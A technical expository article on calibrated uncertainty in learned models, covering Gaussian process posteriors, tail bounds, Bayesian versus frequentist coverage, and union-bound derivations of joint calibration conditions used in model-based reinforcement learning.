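# Calibrated uncertainty in learned models: confidence bounds that hold jointly for all data and inputs

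## Learned models that report their own uncertainty

A learned model is a function that a computer fits to data in order to predict outputs at inputs where nobody has measured them. For each input, many such models return a prediction and a standard deviation, which estimates how far the prediction may be from the true output. The standard deviation matters when someone acts on the prediction. For example, an engineer tuning a robot's controller needs to know how wrong the model could be, especially where there are no data.

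A model's standard deviation is calibrated, in the strong sense studied here, if with high probability the true function stays within a known number of standard deviations of the model's mean prediction, at every input and after every update. Research on this property began with bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly picks an input, sees a noisy payoff and tries to lose as little as possible. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved bounds of this kind in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, and control engineers soon used them too. The idea was also taken up in model-based reinforcement learning, where a program learns how its surroundings respond to actions and uses what it has learned to plan. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) explicitly assumed calibration in their analysis in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy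 Search and Planning*.

### The unknown function and the noise

Write f for the unknown function and x for an input. Nobody observes f(x) directly. Each measurement adds an error:

y_i = f(x_i) + ε_i

In one example from Srinivas and colleagues, the inputs are sensors spread through a building, f(x) is the temperature at sensor x, and ε is the sensor's error. Each reading drains a battery, so the aim is to learn about f from few readings. After n iterations the model returns a mean μ_n(x) and a standard deviation σ_n(x) for every x, including sensors that nobody has switched on. In the simplest case each iteration adds one measurement, so n is also the number of measurements.

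The deviation σ_n(x) measures uncertainty about f(x), not about the next reading y. The machine-learning literature distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, in this case from having too few data about f. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the outcome itself, in this case the noise ε. More measurements reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction.

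*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out, however, that whether an uncertainty counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. For example, draughts that disturb a thermometer are noise until someone records them and adds them to the inputs. In the set-up above, the choice of x decides what counts as noise, because whatever x does not determine belongs to ε. *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the field usually uses "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. The bounds here concern only the values of f, so two parameter settings that produce the same function count as one.

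### Gaussian processes and their kernels

The Gaussian process is the model with the most complete theory. It is a probability distribution over functions under which the values of a random function f at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. A mean function and a kernel determine the distribution. The mean function can be zero everywhere without real loss of generality, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) informally describes a kernel as a function that outputs the similarity of two inputs. For any finite list of inputs, the table of kernel values must be a possible covariance matrix, so that no weighted sum of function values has a negative variance.

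The distribution before any data is the prior, and conditioning it on the measurements yields the posterior. If the noise is independent and normal with variance λ, the posterior is again a Gaussian process, with mean and variance

μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ y_n

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + λI)⁻¹ k_n(x)

Here y_n is the column of the n measurements, k_n(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each measured input, K_n is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The covariance matrix of the measurements is K_n + λI, where K_n comes from the variation in f and λI from the noise. The two formulas apply the usual rule for conditioning one part of a jointly normal vector on another. The variance starts at its prior value k(x, x), and the data can lower it but never raise it.

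For example, suppose the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which gives every f(x) a prior variance of 1, and the noise variance λ is 0.1. If a single measurement at x = 0 gives y = 1, the matrix K_n + λI is just the number 1.1, so μ_1(x) = k(x, 0)/1.1 and σ_1²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.1.

| Input x | Kernel value k(x, 0) | Mean μ_1(x) | Deviation σ_1(x) | Deviation of a new reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
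| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

At x = 0 the mean is 0.91 rather than 1 because the formula treats part of the reading as noise. At x = 1 the measurement still raises the mean but removes only a third of the variance, and at x = 3 the prediction is almost the same as the prior. The last column is the square root of σ_1² plus the noise variance, because Kanagawa and colleagues show that the variance of a noisy outcome is the posterior variance of f plus that of the noise.

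Repeating the measurement separates the two kinds of uncertainty. After n readings at x = 0, the variance of f there is 0.1/(n + 0.1), so ten readings reduce the standard deviation to about 0.10, and more readings bring it closer to zero. The standard deviation of a new reading, however, never falls below the noise level of 0.32. Readings at x = 0 also do little to reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. For example, σ_n(1) stays above 0.79 however many readings are taken.

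All of this depends on the kernel. The example uses the squared-exponential kernel, whose sample functions are infinitely differentiable. The Matérn family has a smoothness parameter and includes rougher kernels, such as exp(−|x − x′|). With that kernel, the same measurement gives a mean of 0.33 and a deviation of 0.94 at x = 1, instead of 0.55 and 0.82, because the assumption about how quickly f can vary is different.

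The formula for σ_n² does not contain y_n either. Srinivas and colleagues use this fact in their proofs, but it has a drawback. If the reading at x = 0 had been 10, more than nine standard deviations from what the prior predicts, σ_1(0) would still be 0.30. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the measurements lie and what the kernel assumes, so it does not change even when the measured values clearly conflict with those assumptions. Other models, such as ensembles of neural networks, also return a mean and a standard deviation, but they have no closed formulas whose assumptions one can inspect in this way.

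### Tail bounds

If f really is a draw from the prior and the noise is as assumed, then given the data the ratio Z = (f(x) − μ_n(x))/σ_n(x) has a standard normal distribution. To turn a standard deviation into a bound one needs to know how rarely Z is large. Nearly every later argument uses the inequality

P(|Z| > c) ≤ exp(−c²/2) for every c > 0.

Srinivas and colleagues include a short proof. For r ≥ c, r² = c² + (r − c)² + 2c(r − c), so the normal density at r is the product of exp(−c²/2), a normal density centred at c, and exp(−c(r − c)). The last factor is at most 1, so dropping it and integrating from c upwards bounds the upper tail's probability by ½ exp(−c²/2), because half of a normal distribution lies above its centre. The same bound holds for the lower tail.

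The inequality is somewhat loose. At c = 2 it gives 0.135, where the exact probability is 0.046. It is useful because it can be solved for c: a failure probability of δ requires c = √(2 log(1/δ)), with the natural logarithm. This gives 2.45 for δ = 0.05 (the exact value is 1.96) and only 5.26 for δ = one in a million. Because c grows so slowly as δ shrinks, a guarantee can cover many inputs without making the bound much wider.

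Real noise is seldom exactly normal, and many results ask for less. A zero-mean noise variable ε is sub-Gaussian with constant R if

E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2) for every real number s.

The right-hand side is the value for normal noise with standard deviation R, so in this sense the condition makes large errors at least as rare as under that normal distribution. It implies P(|ε| > c) ≤ 2 exp(−c²/(2R²)). Curi and colleagues note that the class contains normal noise and any zero-mean noise with bounded support. For instance, a zero-mean error that never exceeds a in size satisfies the condition with R = a. When earlier results influence where the next measurement is taken, the condition has to hold given everything observed so far. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) assume this in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. They also point out that their bound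 holds even if the λ in the posterior formulas does not match the real noise, which R describes. In that case λ is a setting of the algorithm.

### Two readings of "with probability 1−δ"

The meaning of a statement such as "f(x) lies within 2σ_n(x) of μ_n(x) with probability 0.95" depends on what is treated as random. In the Bayesian reading, f is a random draw from the prior, and the probability refers to the posterior distribution of f given the data. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability for f(x) is a 95% credible interval. In the frequentist reading, f is fixed but unknown, and only the data vary. The interval's coverage is the share of repetitions of the experiment, each with new noise, in which the interval contains f(x). An interval whose coverage exceeds its stated level is conservative.

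Srinivas and colleagues prove theorems in both settings. Some assume that f is drawn from a known Gaussian process. Another allows f to be any function whose complexity, measured in a function space that the kernel defines, stays under a given limit. It uses the same formulas for μ_n and σ_n, even though the prior and the noise model behind them are then wrong. Neither kind of theorem is a special case of the other, because draws from the process are typically too rough to belong to that space.

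For safety, the frequentist reading is usually the one that matters. Fiedler and colleagues describe how control engineers use the data to derive a set of systems that contains the real one with probability at least 1−δ, then design a controller that works for every system in the set. The controller therefore works on the real system with at least that probability. Under the Bayesian reading, a high success rate is an average over all the systems the prior could have produced, which gives no assurance about the particular system the engineer has to control.

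### Why a credible interval can lack coverage

The one-measurement example shows how much the two readings can differ. Coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 95%, but for a single function it can be almost anything. At x = 1 the 95% credible interval is 0.55y ± 1.60. Suppose that f(0) = 0, so that the centre of the interval varies only with the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The interval then contains f(1) in more than 99.9% of repetitions if f(1) = 1, but in only about 1% if f(1) = 2. Both functions are possible under the prior, though the second is unusual because, given f(0) = 0, the prior probability that f(1) lies beyond ±2 is only about 1.2%.

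The reason becomes visible when one splits the error. At x = 1,

μ_1(1) − f(1) = [0.55 f(0) − f(1)] + 0.55 ε.

The variance σ_1²(1) = 0.67 is the sum of the average squares of these two terms. The noise term contributes 0.03 and the bracket 0.64, so about 95% of the reported variance comes from how much functions vary under the prior. Once f is fixed, the bracket is a constant bias. The interval covers if that bias is of a size typical under the prior and fails if it is much larger. At x = 0, next to the data, the proportions are reversed, so coverage depends less on f.

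More data shrinks both the bias and σ_n, so whether it fixes this problem depends on which shrinks faster. That depends on how smooth the prior is compared with the true function. If the prior admits rougher functions than the true one, the intervals tend to be wide enough. For inputs spread uniformly over an interval, *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2017) shows that the coverage of a 95% credible interval approaches 97.6% or 96.9% as data accumulate, depending on the smoothness of the prior. If the prior is too smooth, the intervals tend to be too narrow. For a related class of problems, where f is observed only indirectly, *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) calls the resulting coverage "disastrous".

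In practice nobody knows the right smoothness, so users commonly fit the kernel's scale to the data by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the measurements. This does not reliably fix coverage. Hadji and Szábo (2019), in *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, analysed a prior very close to the squared-exponential one in an idealised, continuous version of regression. Their credible sets are balls that contain all functions within a certain average distance of the posterior mean. The coverage of these balls tends to zero as the data grow for a large class of true functions, those whose coefficients in a suitable expansion decay at a steady polynomial rate. Widening the balls by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) does not prevent this. Coverage fails because the fitted scale is too small, which makes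 the prior too smooth for these functions.

In the same analysis, multiplying the posterior deviation by a constant is enough to restore coverage for very smooth functions, whose coefficients decay exponentially. A factor proportional to log n restores coverage for a much broader class that includes the problematic functions. The posterior deviation can therefore still serve as the basis of a frequentist bound, but finding the right multiplier requires an assumption about f that the posterior formulas do not supply.

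## The joint calibration condition, stated precisely

Much of the theory of model-based reinforcement learning begins by assuming that a suitable multiplier exists. Curi and colleagues state the assumption for a system that moves from one state to the next. When the system is in state s and the controller takes action a, the next state is f(s, a) + ω, where ω is noise and f is unknown. The controller runs the system for one episode, updates the model with the new data and starts the next episode. Write x for the pair (s, a) and n for the number of the episode. The model is calibrated if there exists a sequence of positive numbers β_n such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

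|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x) jointly for all n ≥ 0 and all x, elementwise.

The number β_n is the scaling factor and δ is the failure probability. The word "elementwise" is there because a state usually has several components, such as a position and a velocity, so f, μ_n and σ_n are vectors. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, give the same condition as a single formula, with j for the component:

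P( |f_j(x) − μ_{n,j}(x)| ≤ β_n(δ) σ_{n,j}(x) for all x, all j and all n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

They call a model with this property "all-time calibrated" and credit the definition to a 2023 paper from the same group, *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation*. In it, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues estimate how well a controller would perform, using only a fixed set of recorded data. Their definition covers all inputs and all components but only one dataset, because no more data arrive. Curi and colleagues had already required the bound for all n in 2020, and later papers whose algorithms keep learning added this requirement to the 2023 definition. Since statisticians also use "calibrated" for a different property, "joint calibration" is a safer name for the condition that includes all inputs and all iterations.

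### Plausible sets

The condition has an equivalent form in terms of sets of functions. The plausible set M_n contains every function g that stays within the bounds of iteration n:

M_n = { g : |g_j(x) − μ_{n,j}(x)| ≤ β_n σ_{n,j}(x) for all x and all j }.

Joint calibration means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, f lies in all of these sets at once. *NeoRL* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2024) defines it as f belonging to the intersection of M_0, M_1, M_2 and so on.

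Every member of M_n has the form μ_n(x) + β_n σ_n(x) η(x), where each component of η(x) lies between −1 and 1. Choosing a plausible function is therefore the same as choosing η, and Curi and colleagues use this to search the set. Under this definition, η can jump between −1 and 1 from one input to the next, so even when f is known to be smooth, M_n contains many very jagged functions that the other assumptions rule out.

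The plausible sets need not shrink as data accumulates. In the example of a single measured input, readings at x = 0 never bring σ_n(1) below 0.79. If β_n rises from 2 to 3 as readings accumulate, the bound at x = 1 widens from 1.6 to about 2.4 on either side, although the model has only gained data. Intersecting the sets prevents this. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) defines calibration in episode n by the intersection of all plausible sets up to that episode. At each input, the lower bound is then the highest lower bound so far, and the upper bound is the lowest upper bound so far. Under joint calibration, the intersection keeps the same confidence level, because f lies in every set on the same event of probability 1 − δ. The algorithm in *NeoRL* intersects the latest set only with M_0, so the model is never less certain than at the start.

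M_0 represents what the designer knows before the system runs. According to Wendl and colleagues, it can come from recorded data or from a simulator. For a simulator, μ_0 is the simulated behaviour and the width of the bound is a known limit on the gap between simulation and reality. The definition of a plausible set does not require a Gaussian process.

If the highest lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound at some input, the intersection is empty, so at least one bound has failed. A nonempty intersection does not show that all the bounds hold, because f may still lie outside it.

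### What the condition covers

The condition applies to f(x), not the noisy outcome. After ten readings at x = 0 in the earlier example, σ_n(0) is 0.10, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Only about 45% of new readings would fall within two σ_n of the mean, even though the bound on f may be valid. Counting how many outcomes fall inside the bounds therefore can't confirm joint calibration.

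In a system with states and actions, f describes a single step. Curi and colleagues point out that their method needs the model to be calibrated only for one-step predictions. Their planner builds longer predictions by applying the one-step bounds repeatedly.

Every component of the output must satisfy its own bound, with the same β_n. At each input, the bounds form a box centered at μ_n(x) with sides of length 2β_n σ_{n,j}(x). Extra components make the condition harder to meet, just as extra inputs do. If ten components have independent errors and each bound holds with probability 0.95, all ten hold with probability about 0.60.

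"For all x" includes inputs far from any data, and "for all n" includes an unlimited number of updates. Suppose someone keeps measuring at one input and recomputes the 95% interval after each reading. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far running averages stray from their limit, the interval will eventually miss f(x) with probability one. Scaling the interval by a constant factor is therefore not enough, even for a single input.

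The failure probability δ applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.05, on average at least 19 runs in 20 contain no violation at any input or iteration. In the remaining runs, the condition doesn't limit the size or number of violations. In the frequentist reading, the probability is over the noise and any randomness in the choice of inputs.

The scaling factor may depend on n and δ but not on x, so one number must work at every input. Several papers also require that β_n never decrease as n grows. This loses no generality, because replacing β_n with the largest value so far only widens the bounds. The other differences are notational. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) pairs β_n with μ_{n−1} and σ_{n−1}, the model available at the start of iteration n. Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier as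 the square root of β, so β = 9 in their notation corresponds to β_n = 3 here.

### The order of the quantifiers

In the formula above, "for all" is inside the probability. Moving it outside gives a much weaker statement. Suppose a model makes predictions at 1,000 inputs with independent errors, and each interval contains f(x) with probability 0.95. On average, 50 intervals miss f(x), and the probability that none do is 0.95^1000, or about 5 in 10^23. Each interval has its stated coverage, but in practice they never all hold at once. If the errors are also normal, widening the intervals from ±1.96 to ±4.05 standard deviations would raise the joint probability to 0.95.

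There are several possible positions for the two "for all" clauses, and each gives a different guarantee:

| Statement with δ = 0.05 | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| For each x and each n, the bound holds with probability 0.95 | Every run contains misses |
| For each n, the bounds hold at all x together with probability 0.95 | Almost every long run contains an iteration with a miss |
| For each x, the bounds hold at all n together with probability 0.95 | Every run contains an input with a miss |
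| With probability 0.95, the bounds hold at all x and all n together | At most one run in 20, on average, contains any miss |

The first row is a pointwise guarantee. The second corresponds to the condition of Rothfuss and colleagues, which concerns one fixed dataset, and the last corresponds to joint calibration.

Pointwise coverage does not determine joint coverage, and the two can differ even when misses at different inputs are not independent. Suppose there are 20 inputs and exactly one interval misses in each run, at an input chosen uniformly at random. Each interval then has 95% coverage, but the probability that all 20 intervals hold at once is zero. If each interval still has 95% coverage but they all succeed or fail together, that probability is 0.95.

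The difference matters most when someone uses the predictions to choose an input, because a pointwise guarantee applies only to an input fixed in advance. Suppose that f is zero at all 1,000 inputs and that the predictions have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest prediction is then 3.2 too high on average, and the 95% interval at that input contains f in only about one in 10^11 repetitions. Under joint calibration, the bounds hold at every input on the same event, so it does not matter how someone picks the input.

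Papers do not always make the order clear. Ganguly and colleagues put "with probability at least 1−δ" at the end of their condition, so readers can tell only from the word "jointly" that one event covers everything. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) has a lemma that bounds the true value of every controller in every episode by an optimistic estimate, but it puts "for all" before the probability. Read literally, the lemma allows a different failure event for each controller and episode. Elsewhere the paper describes these bounds as "anytime", which suggests the joint reading, and its main theorem adds up losses over all episodes, so it needs bounds that hold in all of them together.

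### Simultaneous confidence bands

Statisticians studied joint guarantees for functions long before anyone applied them to learning algorithms. One such guarantee is a simultaneous confidence band, a region around a fitted curve that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. Working and Hotelling derived one for straight trend lines in *Applications of the Theory of Error to the Interpretation of Trends* (1929).

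The straight line shows how a bound can hold at infinitely many inputs without becoming very wide. Let f(x) = a + bx, and suppose that the noise is normal with a known variance. Least squares gives estimates of a and b whose errors are jointly normal. Write e for the pair of errors and Σ for its covariance matrix. The error of the fitted line at x is a weighted sum of the two entries of e, with weights 1 and x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

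(error at x)² / (variance of the error at x) ≤ eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e for every x.

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so bounding it bounds the error everywhere. It has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which exceeds c² with probability exp(−c²/2). Setting this probability to 0.05 gives c = 2.45. A band of 2.45 standard deviations on either side therefore contains the entire line with probability 0.95, whereas a single point needs 1.96. The increase in width is small because the same two unknown numbers determine the errors at all inputs, so those errors are far from independent.

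Scheffé's *A Method for Judging All Contrasts in the Analysis of Variance* (1953) gives a general method for jointly bounding all linear combinations of a set of coefficients. When the noise variance is known, the multiplier is 4.28 for a function with 10 unknown coefficients and 11.15 for one with 100. It depends on the number of coefficients, not the number of inputs. Bounds for Gaussian processes are similar, but use a measure of the size of the function class instead of the number of coefficients.

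Like joint calibration bands, these classical bands are a mean plus or minus a fixed multiple of a standard deviation that varies with x. But they are for a single dataset of predetermined size, as in the second row of the table above, and they assume that f is a line or some other combination of known functions.

### Frequency calibration

In forecasting, "calibrated" has another meaning. A weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each day is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that forecasters who update their beliefs by the rules of probability must be certain that they will turn out to be calibrated. This certainty depends on their own prior, so, like a credible interval, it can be misleading if the prior is wrong.

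For numerical predictions, frequency calibration means that stated probabilities match long-run frequencies, so 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes on average. In their paper's supplementary material, Rothfuss and colleagues measure it on data not used for training. They compare each of ten probability levels, from 0.1 to 0.99, with the share of outcomes below the corresponding predicted quantile, and average the squared differences over all levels and components. A perfect score requires the right shares only over the whole dataset, not at each input.

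Neither kind of calibration implies the other. For example, a model whose predicted standard deviations are ten times too large can be jointly calibrated, because its bounds on f may well hold at every input and every iteration. But it is not frequency calibrated, because its 90% intervals contain practically all outcomes. This error does not invalidate a safety guarantee, although such wide bounds may be useless.

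The opposite failure, where a model passes the calibration test but its bounds don't hold everywhere, is more dangerous. Suppose a model's 90% intervals always contain the outcome at 900 of 1,000 inputs and never at the other 100. If test inputs come evenly from all 1,000, the intervals contain 90% of outcomes and pass the test at that level, but they fail to hold at all inputs in every run. The average also depends on how often each input occurs. If a controller visits only the 100 bad inputs, its 90% intervals never contain the outcome.

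Recalibrating a neural network does not guarantee that it satisfies the joint condition, though it is common to suggest otherwise. Curi and colleagues write that networks are not calibrated in general but can be recalibrated to satisfy this condition. The method they cite adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. Rothfuss and colleagues use the same method but state that it does not guarantee calibration in their formal sense, and the example of the 100 bad inputs confirms this. They also report that recalibrated networks reliably gave conservative estimates in their experiments, which is evidence about those tasks but not a bound for all inputs.

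### Why "there exists a β_n" says little

The assumption of Curi and colleagues requires only that some sequence β_n exists, which, read literally, is very easy to satisfy. Suppose f lies between −1 and 1 and we clip the model's predictions to the same range. The error then never exceeds 2. If σ_n(x) is at least some positive number s_n at every input, setting β_n = 2/s_n makes the bound hold everywhere with certainty, whatever the data.

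For a Gaussian process one can write this sequence down. In the earlier example, the variance of f at an input is never below 0.1/(n + 0.1), its value when all n readings are at that input. So

β_n = 2 √((n + 0.1)/0.1)

always works. It equals about 20 after ten readings and 200 after a thousand. However, β_n σ_n(x) is then at least 2 at every input, so the bounds never exclude any value between −1 and 1 wherever the prediction is zero, and elsewhere they are just as wide. The model formally satisfies the condition while its bounds add nothing to what was known before the first reading.

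The condition therefore has content only if two further things are true. The first is that β_n is known, because an algorithm that uses the bounds needs an actual number. The exploration algorithm of Sukhija and colleagues takes β_n(δ) as part of the model, although they assume only that it exists. Curi and colleagues remark that in practice β_n sets the balance between exploring and exploiting what the model has already learned. Choosing β_n for good performance may be sensible, but it does not guarantee that the bounds hold.

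The product β_n σ_n(x) must also shrink where data accumulate. In the trivial example, β_n grows like √n, which cancels the fastest possible decrease in σ_n. For functions of limited complexity, *NeoRL* cites a valid β_n proportional to the square root of the information gain, a measure of how much n observations can reveal about f. With the squared-exponential kernel, this β_n grows only like a power of log n, while σ_n falls like 1/√n at an input that is observed repeatedly, so the product goes to zero there.

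Sukhija and colleagues (2023) argue that a model's predictions converge to f if its uncertainties vanish in the limit. Under joint calibration, however, the error is at most β_n σ_n, so this conclusion also needs β_n to grow more slowly than σ_n shrinks. The requirement is stricter for plans of several steps. Rothfuss and colleagues show that their lower bound on a controller's value is always valid for a calibrated model but "could potentially be very loose". Their limit on this looseness involves roughly the T-th power of β_n for a plan of T steps, so σ_n has to shrink fast enough to outweigh that factor.

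The same issue affects theorems about learning. Ganguly and colleagues assume calibration and bound the regret, which is the total value lost compared with always making the best choice. For T episodes of H steps, their bound includes the factor β_T^H √T. If β_T grows like √T, this factor is at least T, so the bound does not show that the average regret per episode goes to zero. Their useful result relies on known bounds on β_T for particular kernels, not just on the existence of β_T.

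For some models, no β_n exists. If σ_n(x) is zero and μ_n(x) is wrong, no multiple of σ_n(x) covers the error. This can happen with a Gaussian process if the prior has no variance at some input. For example, the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ gives f(0) = 0 with certainty. If the true value of f(0) is 0.3, no amount of data will correct the prediction or widen the bound there.

Ensembles of neural networks can fail in a similar way. Rothfuss and colleagues use the spread among the predictions of five networks as the epistemic standard deviation σ_n. If all five predict the same wrong value, σ_n is zero, and no scaling factor β_n can make the bound contain the true value. If their predictions are wrong and nearly identical, β_n must be very large, and it has to be the same at every input. For example, if the error is 0.5 at an input where σ_n is 0.001, β_n must be at least 500, which makes the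 bound at least ±100 at an input where σ_n is 0.2.

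## Union bounds over many inputs and unlimited iterations

For a Gaussian process on a finite set of inputs, we can compute a β_n if we assume that f is drawn from the model's own prior and that the noise is normal with the assumed variance. Srinivas and colleagues prove this as a lemma for their regret bounds. Their short proof uses only the normal tail bound and the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs to at most the sum of their probabilities.

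### The derivation

Let D be the set of inputs and |D| their number. The model available in iteration n rests on the n − 1 earlier measurements, so the lemma pairs β_n with μ_{n−1} and σ_{n−1}. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ_{n−1}(x)| ≤ β_n σ_{n−1}(x) for all x in D and all n ≥ 1,

where β_n = √(2 log(|D| π_n/δ)) and π_n = π²n²/6.

Start with one input and one iteration. Given the data so far, f(x) is normal with mean μ_{n−1}(x) and standard deviation σ_{n−1}(x), so the tail bound gives

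P( |f(x) − μ_{n−1}(x)| > β_n σ_{n−1}(x) ) ≤ exp(−β_n²/2).

By the union bound, the probability of a miss at one or more of the |D| inputs in iteration n is at most |D| exp(−β_n²/2).

There are infinitely many iterations, so if each had the same positive failure probability, the sum would be infinite. Srinivas and colleagues give iteration n the share δ/π_n of the total failure probability δ. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to exactly δ. Setting |D| exp(−β_n²/2) equal to δ/π_n and solving for β_n gives the formula above. A second union bound, over the iterations, completes the proof.

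With δ = 0.05, the first iteration gets a share of 0.030, the tenth 0.0003 and the hundredth 0.000003. Other splits work too, since the proof needs only positive numbers π_n whose reciprocals add up to 1. If we know in advance that the run will last 100 iterations, we can give each one δ/100. For 1,000 inputs, β_n is then 5.39 at every iteration, whereas under the formula above it rises from 4.56 to 6.26.

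### What the guarantee costs

The table shows β_n for δ = 0.05.

| Number of inputs | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 4.02 | 5.04 | 6.62 |
| 1,000 | 4.56 | 5.48 | 6.26 | 7.59 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.88 | 6.62 | 7.28 | 8.45 |

β_t depends on the number of inputs, the number of iterations and 1/δ through the square root of a logarithm. Going from one input to a thousand multiplies β_1 by 1.7, and going from a thousand to a million multiplies it by 1.3. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 increases β_t as much as moving from iteration 1 to iteration 10.

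For large n, β_n grows roughly like 2√(log n), much more slowly than the √n that made the trivial bounds useless. In the earlier example of repeated readings at x = 0, where D contains only that input, the bound β_n σ_{n−1}(0) is ±0.41 after ten readings, ±0.16 after 100 and ±0.02 after 10,000.

Srinivas and colleagues consider a function with one output. If f has p components, each iteration has p|D| possible misses instead of |D|, so

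β_n = √(2 log(p |D| π_n/δ)).

For 1,000 inputs, having ten components instead of one raises β_1 from 4.56 to 5.04 and β_100 from 6.26 to 6.62. The components may depend on each other in any way, as long as each one, given the data, is normally distributed with the model's mean and standard deviation for it.

### Correlated errors

The proof never assumes that misses at different inputs are independent. For any two events A and B,

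P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and leaving out the last term can only make the right-hand side larger. If two misses never happen together, nothing is lost, as in the earlier example where exactly one of 20 intervals missed in each run. If they usually happen together, the union bound counts almost the same event twice.

The union bound is nearly tight when errors are independent. For 1,000 inputs in a single iteration, with all of δ = 0.05 assigned to that iteration, the union bound with exact normal probabilities gives c = 4.06, compared with the 4.05 found earlier for independent errors. Using the simpler tail bound exp(−c²/2) raises c to 4.45, so most of the slack comes from the tail bound.

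On a smooth function, however, the errors at neighbouring inputs are nearly equal. For the straight line discussed earlier, 2.45 standard deviations are enough, but the union bound gives 4.45 for 1,000 points and 5.80 for a million. It keeps growing as the grid becomes finer, although the function stays the same. Smooth curves that are not straight behave similarly. For the squared-exponential kernel from the first example, with inputs between 0 and 10, a multiplier of about 2.9 covers every point with probability 0.95 before any data are observed. This follows from Rice's formula, which gives the average number of times a smooth random curve crosses a level.

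An experiment by Srinivas and colleagues is consistent with this slack. They drew functions from a squared-exponential prior on 1,000 points and, with δ = 0.1, searched for the maximum over 1,000 iterations by always measuring where μ + βσ was highest. The search did better when they divided β² by 5, which lowers β at the last iteration from 6.86 to 3.07. But they chose this factor by cross-validation to improve the search, so the result does not show that the narrower bounds still held everywhere.

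### Inputs chosen from earlier results

A learning algorithm usually uses its earlier readings to choose where to measure next. Under the Bayesian interpretation, the proof still holds. The readings y_1, …, y_{n−1} determine which inputs the algorithm chose, so given those readings the inputs are no longer random. The joint density of f and the readings is the prior density of f times the density of each y_i given f(x_i). The selection rule adds no factor that depends on f, so the posterior is the same as if someone had fixed these inputs in advance. This is also true if the rule makes random choices, provided the randomness carries no information about f.

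The same reasoning covers someone who uses the data to pick which prediction to rely on. Suppose the values of f at 1,000 inputs are independent standard normals under the prior, and each input gets one reading with noise variance 1. The posterior mean at an input is y/2, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the person picks the input with the highest posterior mean. If f comes from the prior, the 95% credible interval there contains f(x) in exactly 95% of repetitions, because halving the readings corrects for the selection. If f is instead zero everywhere, the interval contains zero in 99.4% of repetitions at an input fixed in advance, but in only 6% at the chosen input.

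Srinivas and colleagues use this advantage of the Bayesian reading in another lemma, which bounds the error only at the input the algorithm picks in each iteration. The multiplier √(2 log(π_n/δ)), without the factor |D|, is then enough. For n = 100 and δ = 0.05, it is 5.04 for any number of inputs, compared with 6.26 for 1,000 inputs with |D|.

Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, apply the same idea to deciding when to stop a search. Their rule stops once an upper bound on the gap between the best value and the value at the current input falls below a chosen tolerance, so a tighter bound lets the search stop after fewer measurements. At the current input, they omit the union over a grid and replace the simple tail bound with the exact normal probability. The exact two-sided probability alone would lower 5.04 to 4.67. But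 they keep π_n = π²n²/6, and because the stopping time depends on the data, the error probabilities must still be summed over every iteration at which the search might stop.

For a fixed f, the conditioning step fails because the noise is the only source of randomness, and the selected inputs already depend on it. For example, suppose f(x) = 0, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and an experimenter takes a second reading at x only if the first is negative. Negative first readings are then averaged with a second reading but positive ones are not, so the average is 0.20 too high in expectation, even though each reading's error has mean zero. For fixed f, Srinivas and colleagues replace the conditioning step with a martingale inequality, which allows each new measurement to depend on earlier noise.

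### Checking after every observation

Splitting δ over the iterations makes the multiplier grow. Some growth is necessary even though consecutive models share almost all their data, because any constant multiplier eventually fails, even at a single input.

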